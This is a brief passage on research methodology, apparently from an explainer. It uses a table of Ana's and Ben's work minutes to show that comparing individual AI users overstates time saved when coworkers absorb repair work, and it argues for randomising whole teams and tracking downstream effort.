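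| | Without AI | Ana has AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 480 | 435 |
| Ben | 480 | 510 |
| Total | 960 | 945 |

If the researcher compares Ana with Ben, AI appears to save 75 minutes, but the team saved 15. Randomly assigning whole teams would avoid this error, because Ana and Ben would both be in the group with AI, and the time Ben spends on repairs would be subtracted from the time AI saves. The researcher would also have to record the hours of everyone who handles the work until a client or manager accepts it, including people outside the team. For code, that would mean tracking the work for months.
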